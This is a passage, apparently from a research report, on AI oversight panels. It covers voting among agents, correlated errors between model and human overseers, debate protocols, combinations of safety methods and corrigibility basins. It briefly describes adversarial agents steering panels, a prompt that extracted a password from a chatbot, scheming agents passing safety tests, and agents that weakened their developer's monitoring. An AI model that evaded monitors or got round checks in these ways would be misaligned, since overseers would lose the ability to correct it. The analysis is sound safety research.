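If all three agents are aligned, the action should be fine. If two or more are adversarial, the procedure probably fails, but the chance of that is only about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%. The outcome therefore depends mainly on the case where exactly one agent is adversarial, which has a probability of about 3ε, or 3%. Picking a proposal at random in this case would choose the bad one a third of the time, so the overall failure rate would be about 1%, the same as for a single agent.

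The procedure reduces the failure rate only if aligned agents can recognise each other, or good proposals, better than chance. If they always do, the failure rate falls from order ε to order ε². Christiano called this roughly the best case and expected a smaller improvement in general. For example, if two aligned agents still lose to the adversarial one 10% of the time, the failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.3%. Repeating the procedure could reduce it further if the aligned agents stay equally good at recognising bad proposals.

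The model also assumes that failure depends on which agent is drawn. If a question causes nearly every copy to fail, taking a vote among three copies makes failure on that question more likely, as with voters who are worse than chance. Christiano treated such weaknesses as a separate problem, security amplification.

Voting is harder to apply to a sequence of decisions than to a single one. Suppose three agents have to reorganise a hospital's records. One wants to sort them by patient, another by department and the third by date, and each proposes a sensible first move towards its own scheme. Choosing one of these moves by vote commits the group to that agent's plan. If that agent later fails, the other two can't carry on because they don't know its plan. Christiano argued that the agents must agree on a common plan detailed enough for any of them to continue from it. It would also be enough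 if any two could form such a plan and the third could arbitrate between them when one failed.

He named three ways in which his scheme differs from running a calculation three times and taking the majority. The most basic is that there may be no single right answer. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and three agents each pick one at random, they will give three different answers 97% of the time. Unless the agents with good answers can agree on one of them, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and voting cannot reduce the failure rate below 1%.

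The agents also need similar abilities. A much more capable adversarial agent could steer the group towards whichever of the two aligned agents' proposals has a flaw too subtle for them to see. Since one of the three is adversarial in about 3% of cases, a sufficiently persuasive one could make the group fail up to three times as often as a single agent. A panel with one very capable AI system and two hurried people might have this problem.

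Finally, agents that argue and criticise one another have less time to think about the task. Deliberation can therefore make each agent less capable, whereas running a calculation three times triples the computation without making any single run worse. Christiano described the trade-off as a race between two steps, combining agents and voting. As an illustration, if a combination step adds 5 units of ability and multiplies the failure rate by 10, while a round of voting removes 1 unit and divides the failure rate by 3, then about 2.1 rounds of voting cancel the extra failures and leave a net gain of 2.9 units. If each round removed 3 units instead, the agent would lose ability overall. Christiano thought a favourable balance was plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

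### Voting on whether an answer is acceptable

A panel can avoid the problem of many good answers by voting on a single proposal at a time. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026), one language model writes an answer and several others independently approve or reject it. If too few approve, the system discards the answer and the first model writes a new one.

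They tried this on two cases chosen because the models failed often. In one, a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. In the other, a prompt tricked a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 into revealing a password 22% of the time.

| | Mathematics under pressure | Protecting a password |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without checkers | 62% | 22% |
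| One checker approves a good answer | 73% | 95% |
| One checker approves a bad answer | 21% | 18% |
| Failure rate with six checkers | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Predicted by a simple formula | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Predicted with separate approval rates for each answer | 17.2% | 4.2% |

The paper gives the rule as at least four approvals out of six, but its simple formula produces the predictions above only if three approvals are enough, which lets a tied vote through. With a threshold of four, the formula would predict a failure rate of about 4% on the mathematics problem and an average cost per accepted answer about 9 times that of an unchecked answer, compared with the measured 6.6 times.

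The simple formula assumes that checkers find all bad answers equally suspicious. In practice, some bad answers fool most checkers, and these make up a larger share of the bad answers that survive a stricter vote. For the mathematics problem, the simple formula implies that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion costs 50 times as much as an unchecked answer. Allowing for differences between answers raises this to 109 times.

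Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can be made arbitrarily small if at least one good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad answer. Good answers don't need to agree or even be common. Their experiment can't establish this condition beyond the sampled answers, and they say nobody can fully guarantee it when there are enormously many possible answers. As in *Odds Law*, the guarantee also depends on the most convincing bad answer an adversarial agent could find. If that answer wins more approval than any honest one, the vote will eventually select it as checkers are added and the threshold is raised.

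### A million steps without an error

The most impressive demonstration of voting among language models so far used a task with a single right answer at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, MAKER, which solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). An agent that errs once in 1,000 moves would almost certainly fail within the first 1% of the task.

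MAKER gives each move to a fresh agent that sees only the current position, the previous move and a written procedure for finding the next one. Several agents answer independently, and the system keeps asking until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to the same rival, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

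The formula follows from comparing a sequence of votes with its opposite. If a sequence ends with the right answer *k* votes ahead, flipping every vote makes the wrong answer win by *k*. The original sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the flipped one. The odds of a right result therefore grow by a factor of *p* / (1 − *p*) with each extra vote of lead, much as they grow in *Odds Law* when independent checks are stacked.

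For the whole puzzle, the formula gives:

| Each vote is right | Lead required | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | Almost zero |
| 90% | 8 | 97.6% |
| 99% | 3 | 34% |
| 99% | 4 | 98.9% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. When each vote is right 90% of the time, reaching a lead of eight takes about ten votes per move on average. If votes are right less than half the time, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

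Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model, and a required lead of three votes. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The system discarded answers that ran past 750 tokens (the word fragments that models process) or had the wrong format, and requested new ones instead of trying to repair them. Preliminary tests had suggested that such answers came from confused agents.

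Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. In the sample answers the paper prints, two of the three competing candidates contain the same mistake. The agents that wrote them read a list of disks from the wrong end and so moved disk 13 illegally. The two answers counted as separate candidates only because they recorded the resulting position differently. This split the votes for the illegal move, which made it easier for the right answer to pull ahead.

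Having many possible answers can help a vote because the wrong votes may scatter among them, letting the right answer win with less than half of the vote. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that AI agents that err will not converge on the same wrong answer, that their errors are independent, and that their error rate is below one half. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* puts the number of samples needed at roughly the inverse square of the right answer's margin over its closest rival, so halving that margin requires about four times as many samples. When overseers can only vote yes or no, all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

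Splitting the task into tiny steps mattered as much as having exact answers. Voting requires whole answers to match, and each added step lowers the chance that an agent gets its whole answer right. According to the paper's cost formula, if each step is 99% reliable, giving each agent 100 steps instead of one multiplies the total cost by about 2.7, and giving each agent 1,000 steps multiplies it by more than 20,000. The experimenters also knew every correct move in advance, so they could measure the model's accuracy on a sample before paying for the full run.

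Judgments about values are rarely easy to compare or check. Two good reviewers may describe the same concern in different words or recommend different remedies. A yes-or-no question makes their answers comparable, but someone still has to choose the question. Many such questions also have no answer key, so a designer can't check that reviewers are right more than half the time. If they aren't, adding reviewers could make the majority vote less accurate.

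Dividing the work can also deprive agents of information they need to judge it. Each transfer in a fraud may look ordinary to an agent that sees only that transfer, and each revision in a slow drift may be acceptable by itself. Meyerson and colleagues argue that agents with such a narrow view would be easier to audit and less able to collude. That is an advantage, but the narrow view also makes them poor judges of where the whole process is going. MAKER's agents also never had to choose a goal or a strategy, since the experimenters supplied both. The paper calls following a plan "execution" and leaves "insight", which includes devising the plan, largely to future work.

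MAKER is therefore good evidence that redundancy can keep an agent faithful to an exact procedure over a very long run. Overseers could use redundancy for checks that follow such a procedure, such as confirming at every revision that a list of permissions still matches the approved one. A conventional program would often cost less to run for these checks.

### Noticing that the overseers have failed

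In *Godzilla Strategies*, alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects relying on AI systems to oversee other AI systems, comparing such plans to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He argues that even if researchers solve every problem they can think of, something unexpected will still go wrong, and these plans have no way to recover. People use an AI overseer because they can't see the relevant problems themselves, so they won't see when the overseer misses one. In a debate between AI systems, people likewise depend on the debaters to expose errors. When one AI system helps to build the next, any better method of detecting misalignment in the new system would already have been used on the old one.

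A systems engineer replied that the argument would also rule out using one computer to oversee another, which engineers do all the time. Most processors have a watchdog, a separate circuit that restarts them if they stop responding. A complicated program may plan a route while a much simpler one checks that the route meets the requirements. Safety-critical machines run the same software on three computers and act only if the results agree. The overseer can be unreliable as long as it has a narrow job and does no harm when it fails. If an agent fails 1% of the time and its monitor independently misses 5% of those failures, 0.05% of cases end in an unnoticed failure.

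That calculation assumes the overseers err independently, which is one point of dispute. Wentworth expects AI monitors to fail together when the system they watch starts to think in a new way. Another participant added that ordinary safety engineering deals with accidents. For example, a checksum, a short number computed from a file, reveals random damage but not changes by someone who recomputes the number. Dishonest voters would pose a similar problem for a panel.

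The engineer's examples also rely on failures that somebody has defined in advance. A watchdog doesn't need to understand the program it restarts, because a processor that stops responding has failed whatever it was doing. Some AI agent failures, such as an unauthorised payment or a deleted log, can be defined in the same way, and for these the engineer's reply is convincing. Wentworth's objection is much stronger for misalignment that nobody could recognise even after a monitor had pointed to it. He objects to plans that depend mainly on one AI system to save people from another, though he accepts that AI oversight could be added to a plan that had already solved the hard parts of alignment by other means.

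Voting partly answers the claim that failures go unnoticed, because when overseers disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. Among three independent overseers who each err 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases, but in 2.7% the third overseer dissents. If the system holds back every split decision for a person to examine, as the engineer's three computers hold back when their results differ, a wrong verdict gets through unexamined only when all three overseers err, which happens in 0.1% of cases.

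This requires the person to examine 27% of all cases and to be able to tell which side is right. Overseers that share a blind spot would also agree on the cases the person most needs to see.

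## When overseers make the same mistakes

Suppose that each overseer gives a wrong verdict in 10% of cases, and that in 2% of cases all of them are wrong for the same reason, such as a misleading entry in the log they all read. In the other 98% of cases they err independently, each with probability (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98, or 8.2%. A majority of three is wrong whenever the shared error occurs, and otherwise when at least two separate errors coincide:

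0.02 + 0.98 · (3 · 0.082² − 2 · 0.082³) ≈ 3.9%.

With fully independent errors, the figure was 2.8%. The gap widens as the panel grows:

| Overseers | Majority wrong, all errors independent | Majority wrong, 2 points shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.03% |
| Very many | 0% | 2% |

Adding overseers to the vote removes their separate errors but leaves the shared one, so the group's error rate can't fall below 2%. Making each overseer more careful doesn't lower that limit unless the extra care catches the shared error. If the shared error became half as common, nine overseers voting together would be wrong about 1.1% of the time.

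Shared errors also weaken the safeguard of sending every split decision to a person. All three overseers are now wrong together in about 2% of cases instead of 0.1%, so roughly twenty times as many wrong verdicts are unanimous and never reach a person.

### How many overseers a panel is worth

The correlation between two overseers' errors, *r*, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the overseers always err together. If each errs with probability *x* and both err with probability *J*, then

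*r* = (*J* − *x*²) / (*x* · (1 − *x*)).

In the example, two overseers are both wrong in 2.65% of cases, compared with 1% under independence, so *r* is 0.18.

Averaging *n* independent verdicts makes their variance, a standard measure of spread, *n* times smaller. If the verdicts have correlation *r*, the variance shrinks only by a factor of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*).

This is the effective number of overseers. At a correlation (*r*) of 0.18, three overseers are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and nine are equivalent to 3.6. A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/*r*, or 5.4, independent overseers.

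The formula measures how much averaging steadies the panel's vote. It does not measure how often the majority is wrong. Fifty of these overseers have an effective number of five, but five independent overseers would err 0.9% of the time and the fifty still err 2% of the time. The floor depends on how the errors cluster, which a single correlation can't show. In all three panels below, each overseer errs 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.18:

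| How the errors cluster | Three overseers | Nine | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 38% of cases, each errs 27% of the time; elsewhere, never | 6.6% | 2.3% | 0% |
| On 2% of cases, all err; elsewhere, each errs 8.2% of the time | 3.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| On 9.4% of cases, each errs just over half the time; elsewhere, 5.9% | 5.6% | 4.7% | 9.4% |

In the last panel, a large majority is wrong almost as often as a single overseer. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, proved that the floor can lie anywhere from zero up to a limit of

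*r* · *x* · (1 − *x*) / (*r* · *x* · (1 − *x*) + (1/2 − *x*)²),

provided that errors are independent once the difficulty of the case is fixed. A designer who knows only the error rate and the correlation should plan for the upper limit, which is 9.4% here.

The floor also matters when choosing between hiring more reviewers and giving one reviewer more time. In Anchan and Sen's model, a large enough vote beats a single agent with the same total thinking time if the vote's floor is below the error rate the single agent would still have after unlimited thought. With a floor of 2%, a large panel would beat an overseer who still errs 3% of the time when reviewing as carefully as possible, but lose to one who could get down to 1%. This result is a theorem about a simplified model, and the paper's experiments test a different part of that model, which concerns splitting long tasks between agents.

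### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a voting mechanism compares the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version ran on a million test inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but several of them failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

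*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a few kinds of fault accounted for most of these joint failures. People with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also cites ambiguous specifications and common design strategies as causes. The written policy that a panel of overseers enforces is also a specification. If it is ambiguous about, say, whether an agent may reuse a customer's earlier consent, keeping the overseers apart won't stop them from misreading it in the same way.

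The experiment refuted independence, but a later analysis by Hatton, cited in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found that several versions can still be usefully more reliable than one. In the example at the start of this section, three overseers err 3.9% of the time, which is worse than the 2.8% expected if their errors were independent but much better than the 10% for a single overseer.

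### Language models that err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in AI models. They took the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On the one with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

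Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

These figures can't go straight into the panel formulas. Two overseers who are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always agree, so this measure doesn't show how often they are wrong together. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the trend with accuracy, because good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong.

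Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Their measure has the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. It also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of the probability each model gives to each option. In the opening example, two overseers are both right or both wrong in 85.3% of cases, compared with 82% under independence, which gives a score of 0.18. The raw agreement rate hardly reveals the shared error.

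Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. In the more accurate groups, the models' mistakes were more alike on both sets of questions. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the test doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Across all nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

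An overseer can therefore share errors with the agent it checks as well as with other overseers. Anchan and Sen multiply a checker's detection rate by the chance that it does not share the cause of the agent's failure. Suppose an overseer would repair 80% of faults in an unfamiliar agent but shares the cause of half the faults in this one. Its repair rate would then fall to 40%. In the earlier example, where a check follows one revision in ten, that drop nearly doubles the misaligned share.

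### Measured votes on yes-or-no questions

The evidence closest to an oversight panel comes from Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They had each of 28 models vote to approve or reject items with known answers, and collected 174,384 votes. The items came from four tasks: judging whether evidence supports a claim, whether a mathematical solution is right, whether a program works, and whether an answer is true or a common misconception.

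Their model gives every voter a hidden score, part of which all the voters share, and the voter approves if the score falls below a cutoff. The latent correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two voters' scores. For voters who are each right with probability *p*, the error of an unlimited majority settles at

Φ( −Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ ),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Between open models from different families, the average latent correlation was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. At 0.6, voters who each err 10% of the time would err 7.3% of the time in threes, and even an unlimited number would err 4.9% of the time. Adding overseers could only about halve the error.

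The effective-number formula requires the correlation between the errors themselves, so a latent correlation has to be converted first. At a 10% error rate, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary one of about 0.32, which makes a panel equivalent to at most about 3.1 independent overseers. Using 0.6 in the formula would wrongly put that limit at 1.7.

Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations from half of the items and used them to predict how panels would do on the other half. Their predictions explained 97% of the variation in the panels' losses when they allowed for shared errors, but 84% when they assumed independence. Allowing for shared errors made less difference to the choice of voting rule. Simple majorities had an average loss of 60.3 on the study's scale. Choosing the number of approvals to suit the relative severity of the two kinds of mistake reduced this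 to 52.5 when the calculation assumed independence, and to 50.8 when it allowed for shared errors. A designer who ignores shared errors may therefore pick a reasonable rule but be far too confident in it.

### Whether a new random seed makes a new overseer

The easiest panel to set up is one model run several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. *The Six Sigma Agent* assumes that agents' errors are independent, partly because their seeds differ. Under that assumption, 13 agents that each err 5% of the time reach a combined rate of 3.4 errors per million, the Six Sigma manufacturing standard.

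The paper's own measurements contradict the assumption. It reports an error correlation of 0.42, which fell to 0.18 when the temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's output) varied, and to 0.08 across different model families. It also gives a formula for an upper limit on the error of a vote with correlated voters:

(1 − *r*) · (error with independent voters) + *r* · *p*,

where *p* is the error rate of one agent. With *p* at 5% and *r* at 0.08, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. To guarantee 3.4 per million with 13 agents, the formula needs a correlation below about 0.00005. The paper instead puts the tolerable correlation for 11 agents at 0.99, which does not follow from its formula. Eleven agents would miss the target even with no correlation at all.

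The system adds agents when the first five disagree. This is a sensible way to save money when errors are random, but if the first five all make the same error, they will agree and the system won't add more. The paper acknowledges that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share.

In Li and Hai's data, repeated runs of one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, which means they erred on almost exactly the same items. Taking the majority answer of three runs reduced the loss by only 0.001. Repeated runs can still correct random errors on questions the model usually gets right, which is how MAKER succeeded with a single model. They don't help when the model has misunderstood the question.

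### When the best overseer does better alone

Adding weaker overseers for variety also has a drawback. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read saved web pages and list the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. On the seven chemicals with more than one statement, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. Across all nine chemicals, a majority vote on each statement failed in one of 90 runs.

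Tunctürk and colleagues combined these results in a model with a common-cause term for shared errors, as in the example at the start of this section. They assumed that the harder chemicals would make up 80% of the work. They estimated a failure rate of 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini alone and 3.6% to 6.2% for the vote. An estimate based on the actual votes was lower, at 1.2% to 5.0%. That was still not clearly better than GPT-5-mini, the best model, and voting mainly protected against the weakest model.

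The common-cause term raised the upper estimate for the vote only slightly, from 6.1% with no shared errors to 7.1% with all of the strongest model's errors shared. But the term covers only errors that all three models make together, and the strongest model hardly ever failed. The analysis leaves out blind spots shared by only the two weaker models, which would let them outvote the strongest one.

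### Questions that people get wrong together

Human overseers also share errors. In its list of open problems on complexity theory, UK AISI warns that people's biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. It treats this as part of a wider problem called "independence of evidence", in which an AI system might support a claim with many arguments that look separate but rest on one source.

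Scalable oversight uses AI assistance to supervise systems whose work people can't judge unaided. Debate, for example, depends on people's answers to small questions. Asking several people helps when their errors are random, but not when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, so the procedure then has to reach its conclusion through other questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), by Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI, proposes a way to limit the damage from these shared mistakes. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

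In the protocol, one debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may replace the human answers to up to a fraction ε of all questions with any answers he likes. With ideal debaters, Alice can win only if her argument would survive human errors on any set of questions up to that size. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%. Bob can then change 100 answers, so Alice loses if her case depends on any single answer. She also loses if her case has 50 separate supports and Bob can remove them all within that limit.

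Whether people answer 99% of "all questions" correctly depends on which questions are counted. People may be right on 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that all fall within the other 1%. Irving points out that one could instead count only the questions that debates produce, which developers can observe. Bob's allowance would then match the debate, but the assumption that people answer 99% of those questions correctly would be much harder to justify.

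The researcher Wei Dai asked in a comment how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no known answers. He also worried that the questions relevant to any narrow topic are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could reject the human answers to all of them and defeat even a true claim. Irving replied that, for some questions, larger and more expert teams could supply better answers to measure against. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. That procedure finds the most caution that still allows progress, which may be less than the developers need. The protocol can make arguments less dependent on a few human judgments, but it can't certify that the remaining judgments are right.

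The Alignment Project's *Cognitive Science*, a companion list of research problems, suggests testing simpler remedies, such as pooling several people's ratings or weighting them by confidence. Pooling, like any other vote, leaves the errors that raters share. Weighting by confidence would reduce those errors only if people feel less sure when they share an error, and people usually feel sure of a common misconception. Letting raters discuss their answers could help if one of them knows something the others don't, but it could also spread a mistake.

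In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier research in which simple forms of AI assistance seemed to help people evaluate AI systems. They concluded that the results were probably good partly because the people knew facts that the models did not. Such knowledge makes a human overseer a separate source of evidence, and it becomes rarer as models improve.

### Safety methods that fail under the same conditions

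Developers often plan to combine several safety methods so that one works if another fails. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven methods to see where they stand between these extremes:

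- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses another model's ratings
- weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor
- debate
- representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of traits such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals
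- iterated amplification, in which a person divides tasks among AI assistants and a new model learns from the result

They asked whether each method would be vulnerable under seven conditions. "Emergent misalignment" here means that narrow training, such as training on insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in many other areas.

| Method | Safety costs too much | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Checking as hard as doing | Training generalises badly |
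|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

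A developer who combined the first three methods would still be exposed to five of the seven conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, bad generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining the two methods.

The table records Dung and Mai's judgments rather than measurements, and they call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable. They write that the assistants in iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists neither as a failure condition for that method. Two methods with no failure condition in common could also fail at the same time, because the conditions may occur together. For example, early deception would defeat representation engineering and collusion would defeat debate, and a system inclined to deceive its developers might well collude with its debate opponent too.

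### Ten studies with one assumption

If AI agents carry out alignment research, the different pieces of evidence that a new agent is safe may also share errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of ten papers, each providing evidence that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten rest on one theory of how AI agents behave, treating them as independent would make the agent look much safer than it is.

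Suppose the new agent has a 50% chance of scheming, an honest agent would pass every test, and a scheming one would pass each test half the time. After ten independent passes, the chance that the agent is scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the shared theory behind the tests is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass them all. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is still about 17%, and further tests based on the same theory can't bring that chance below one in six.

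The paper traces such correlations to three sources. The AIs doing the research may share weights, training data and the biases of whatever rated their work. The people reviewing the research share biases, and the studies use the same methods and concepts. Human research has the last two problems too, but the paper argues that the first will probably make AI research more correlated, and that the volume of AI research will probably make the correlations harder to find. It does not measure how correlated either kind of research is.

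Comparing studies in pairs may not reveal how they depend on one another. When two fair coins are tossed, for example, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two determine the third. Groups of studies can be related in the same way. Their dependence can also change suddenly, for instance if a new agent learns to manipulate its own training and every study that had ruled this out fails at once. Relying on a few key studies would simplify the calculation, but someone has to choose them, and if an AI agent does, its judgment becomes another shared source of error.

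### Reducing shared errors and allowing for them

Choosing overseers from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies still shared many errors. After accounting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear link between models belonging to the same family and sharing errors on bad items.

Giving overseers different evidence probably helps more than using different brands of model. As Tunctürk and colleagues point out, copying the last agent in a chain can't correct an error that every copy receives from an earlier stage. One overseer could read the agent's code, another could run it on new cases, and a third could examine logs that the agent can't edit. A conventional program that compares a list of permissions with the approved list won't repeat a language model's misinterpretation of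 the policy.

A second overseer that brings separate evidence can be valuable even if it is less accurate. Suppose the first overseer misses 10% of faults. If the second also misses 10%, and half of its misses are faults the first missed too, 5% of all faults get past both. If the second misses 30%, but its misses are independent of the first's, only 3% get past both.

The designer can test for independence by giving all the overseers the same cases with known answers and counting joint errors. In a test of 500 cases, three independent overseers with 10% error rates would all be wrong on the same case about 0.5 times on average. The overseers in the opening example would all be wrong on about ten cases. As in tests of a single checker, the cases have to be distinct. In the chemical study, both weaker models would have failed together in about three runs if their errors were independent, but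 they never did. However, all of Gemini's failures came from one chemical and all of Qwen's came from three others, so the result rested on seven chemicals, and there was a 4 in 7 chance of seeing no overlap by luck.

Tests of this kind can expose a large shared error but can't rule out a very rare one. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. To be 95% confident that two overseers fail together less than once in 100,000 cases, a designer would need to see about 300,000 cases without a joint failure.

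Whatever shared error remains, the designer has to discount agreement accordingly. Suppose five overseers each approve 90% of good revisions, independently, and 10% of bad ones. The table shows how many times more likely each result is for a good revision than for a bad one, first with independent errors and then if all five approve the same 2% of bad revisions:

| Approvals out of five | Independent errors | 2 points shared |
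|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 4 | 729 | 1,642 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 30 |

Suppose five overseers share a blind spot that, when it applies, makes all of them approve. Unanimous approval can then be much weaker evidence of quality than four approvals out of five, because one dissent shows that the blind spot doesn't apply. Real blind spots are rarely so exact, so this example doesn't justify preferring split votes. But Li and Hai also found that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones.

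If all overseers share a blind spot that lets through 2% of bad revisions, a good revision is at most 50 times as likely as a bad one to win unanimous approval, however many overseers vote. When 1% of proposed revisions are bad, at least one in about 5,000 of those approved unanimously will be bad. An agent that makes 10,000 unanimously approved revisions would therefore pick up about two faults on average.

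## Whether the agent's own revisions help or defeat correction

Unlike a memory chip, a self-revising agent takes part in its own repair. It writes many of the revisions that overseers check, and it may also report its own faults, explain its code or help design its successor. It can also work against correction. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. The formulas so far treat the growth factor and the repair rate as fixed. If the agent can change them, whether oversight succeeds depends partly on whether the agent raises or lowers them.

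### A ravine or a balance beam

Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) argues that a corrigible agent's own revisions should help correction. He says that agents generally prefer to build other agents that share their own preferences. If an agent has a distorted picture of what its overseer wants, its successors will inherit the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can work out that the overseer would like the rough version to improve, so each generation should come closer to what the overseer wants.

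Christiano describes corrigibility as a broad "basin of attraction", a mathematical term for the set of starting points from which a system moves to the same resting place. In his view, an agent inside the basin would move back toward corrigibility after a small error, whereas any error would be fatal if alignment required exact values.

Christiano also expects corrigibility to be fairly easy to learn. An agent doesn't need a detailed understanding of human values to predict that someone who presses the off switch wants it to turn off, or that people dislike being lied to. But the agent's reason for accepting correction matters. Christiano's agent accepts it because its overseer wants it to at that moment. If an agent accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it believes it shares with the overseer, a slight difference in those goals could make the two adversaries.

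Christiano called his argument "not at all formal". He accepted that some small changes to a mind would make it stop being corrigible, and that learned corrigibility can't by itself protect against failures of the learning process.

Max Harms, in *0. CAST* (2024), proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal. Most goals give an agent a reason to protect them from change, because an agent that later pursues something else will achieve less of what it wants now. Harms argues that corrigibility is almost the only useful goal that doesn't give an agent this reason. A nearly corrigible agent should therefore help its developers make it more corrigible.

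Christiano's agent improves its own successors, so misalignment shrinks with each revision, which means a growth factor below 1. In Harms's version, people modify the agent with its help. This mainly raises the repair rate, and the agent still needs someone to check it.

Harms also describes a possible opposing effect, in which agents lose corrigibility as they learn because it is "anti-natural". He wrote that he did not know which effect would be stronger. He later added that his mathematical definition of corrigibility had failed and that the basin metaphor had a critical flaw.

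### What a growth factor below 1 would give

In the earlier model of self-reinforcing drift, each revision turns the mean-square distance *M* into *a*² · *M* + *s*², where *s* is the typical size of a random step. If *a* is below 1, this distance settles even without checks, at

*s*² / (1 − *a*²).

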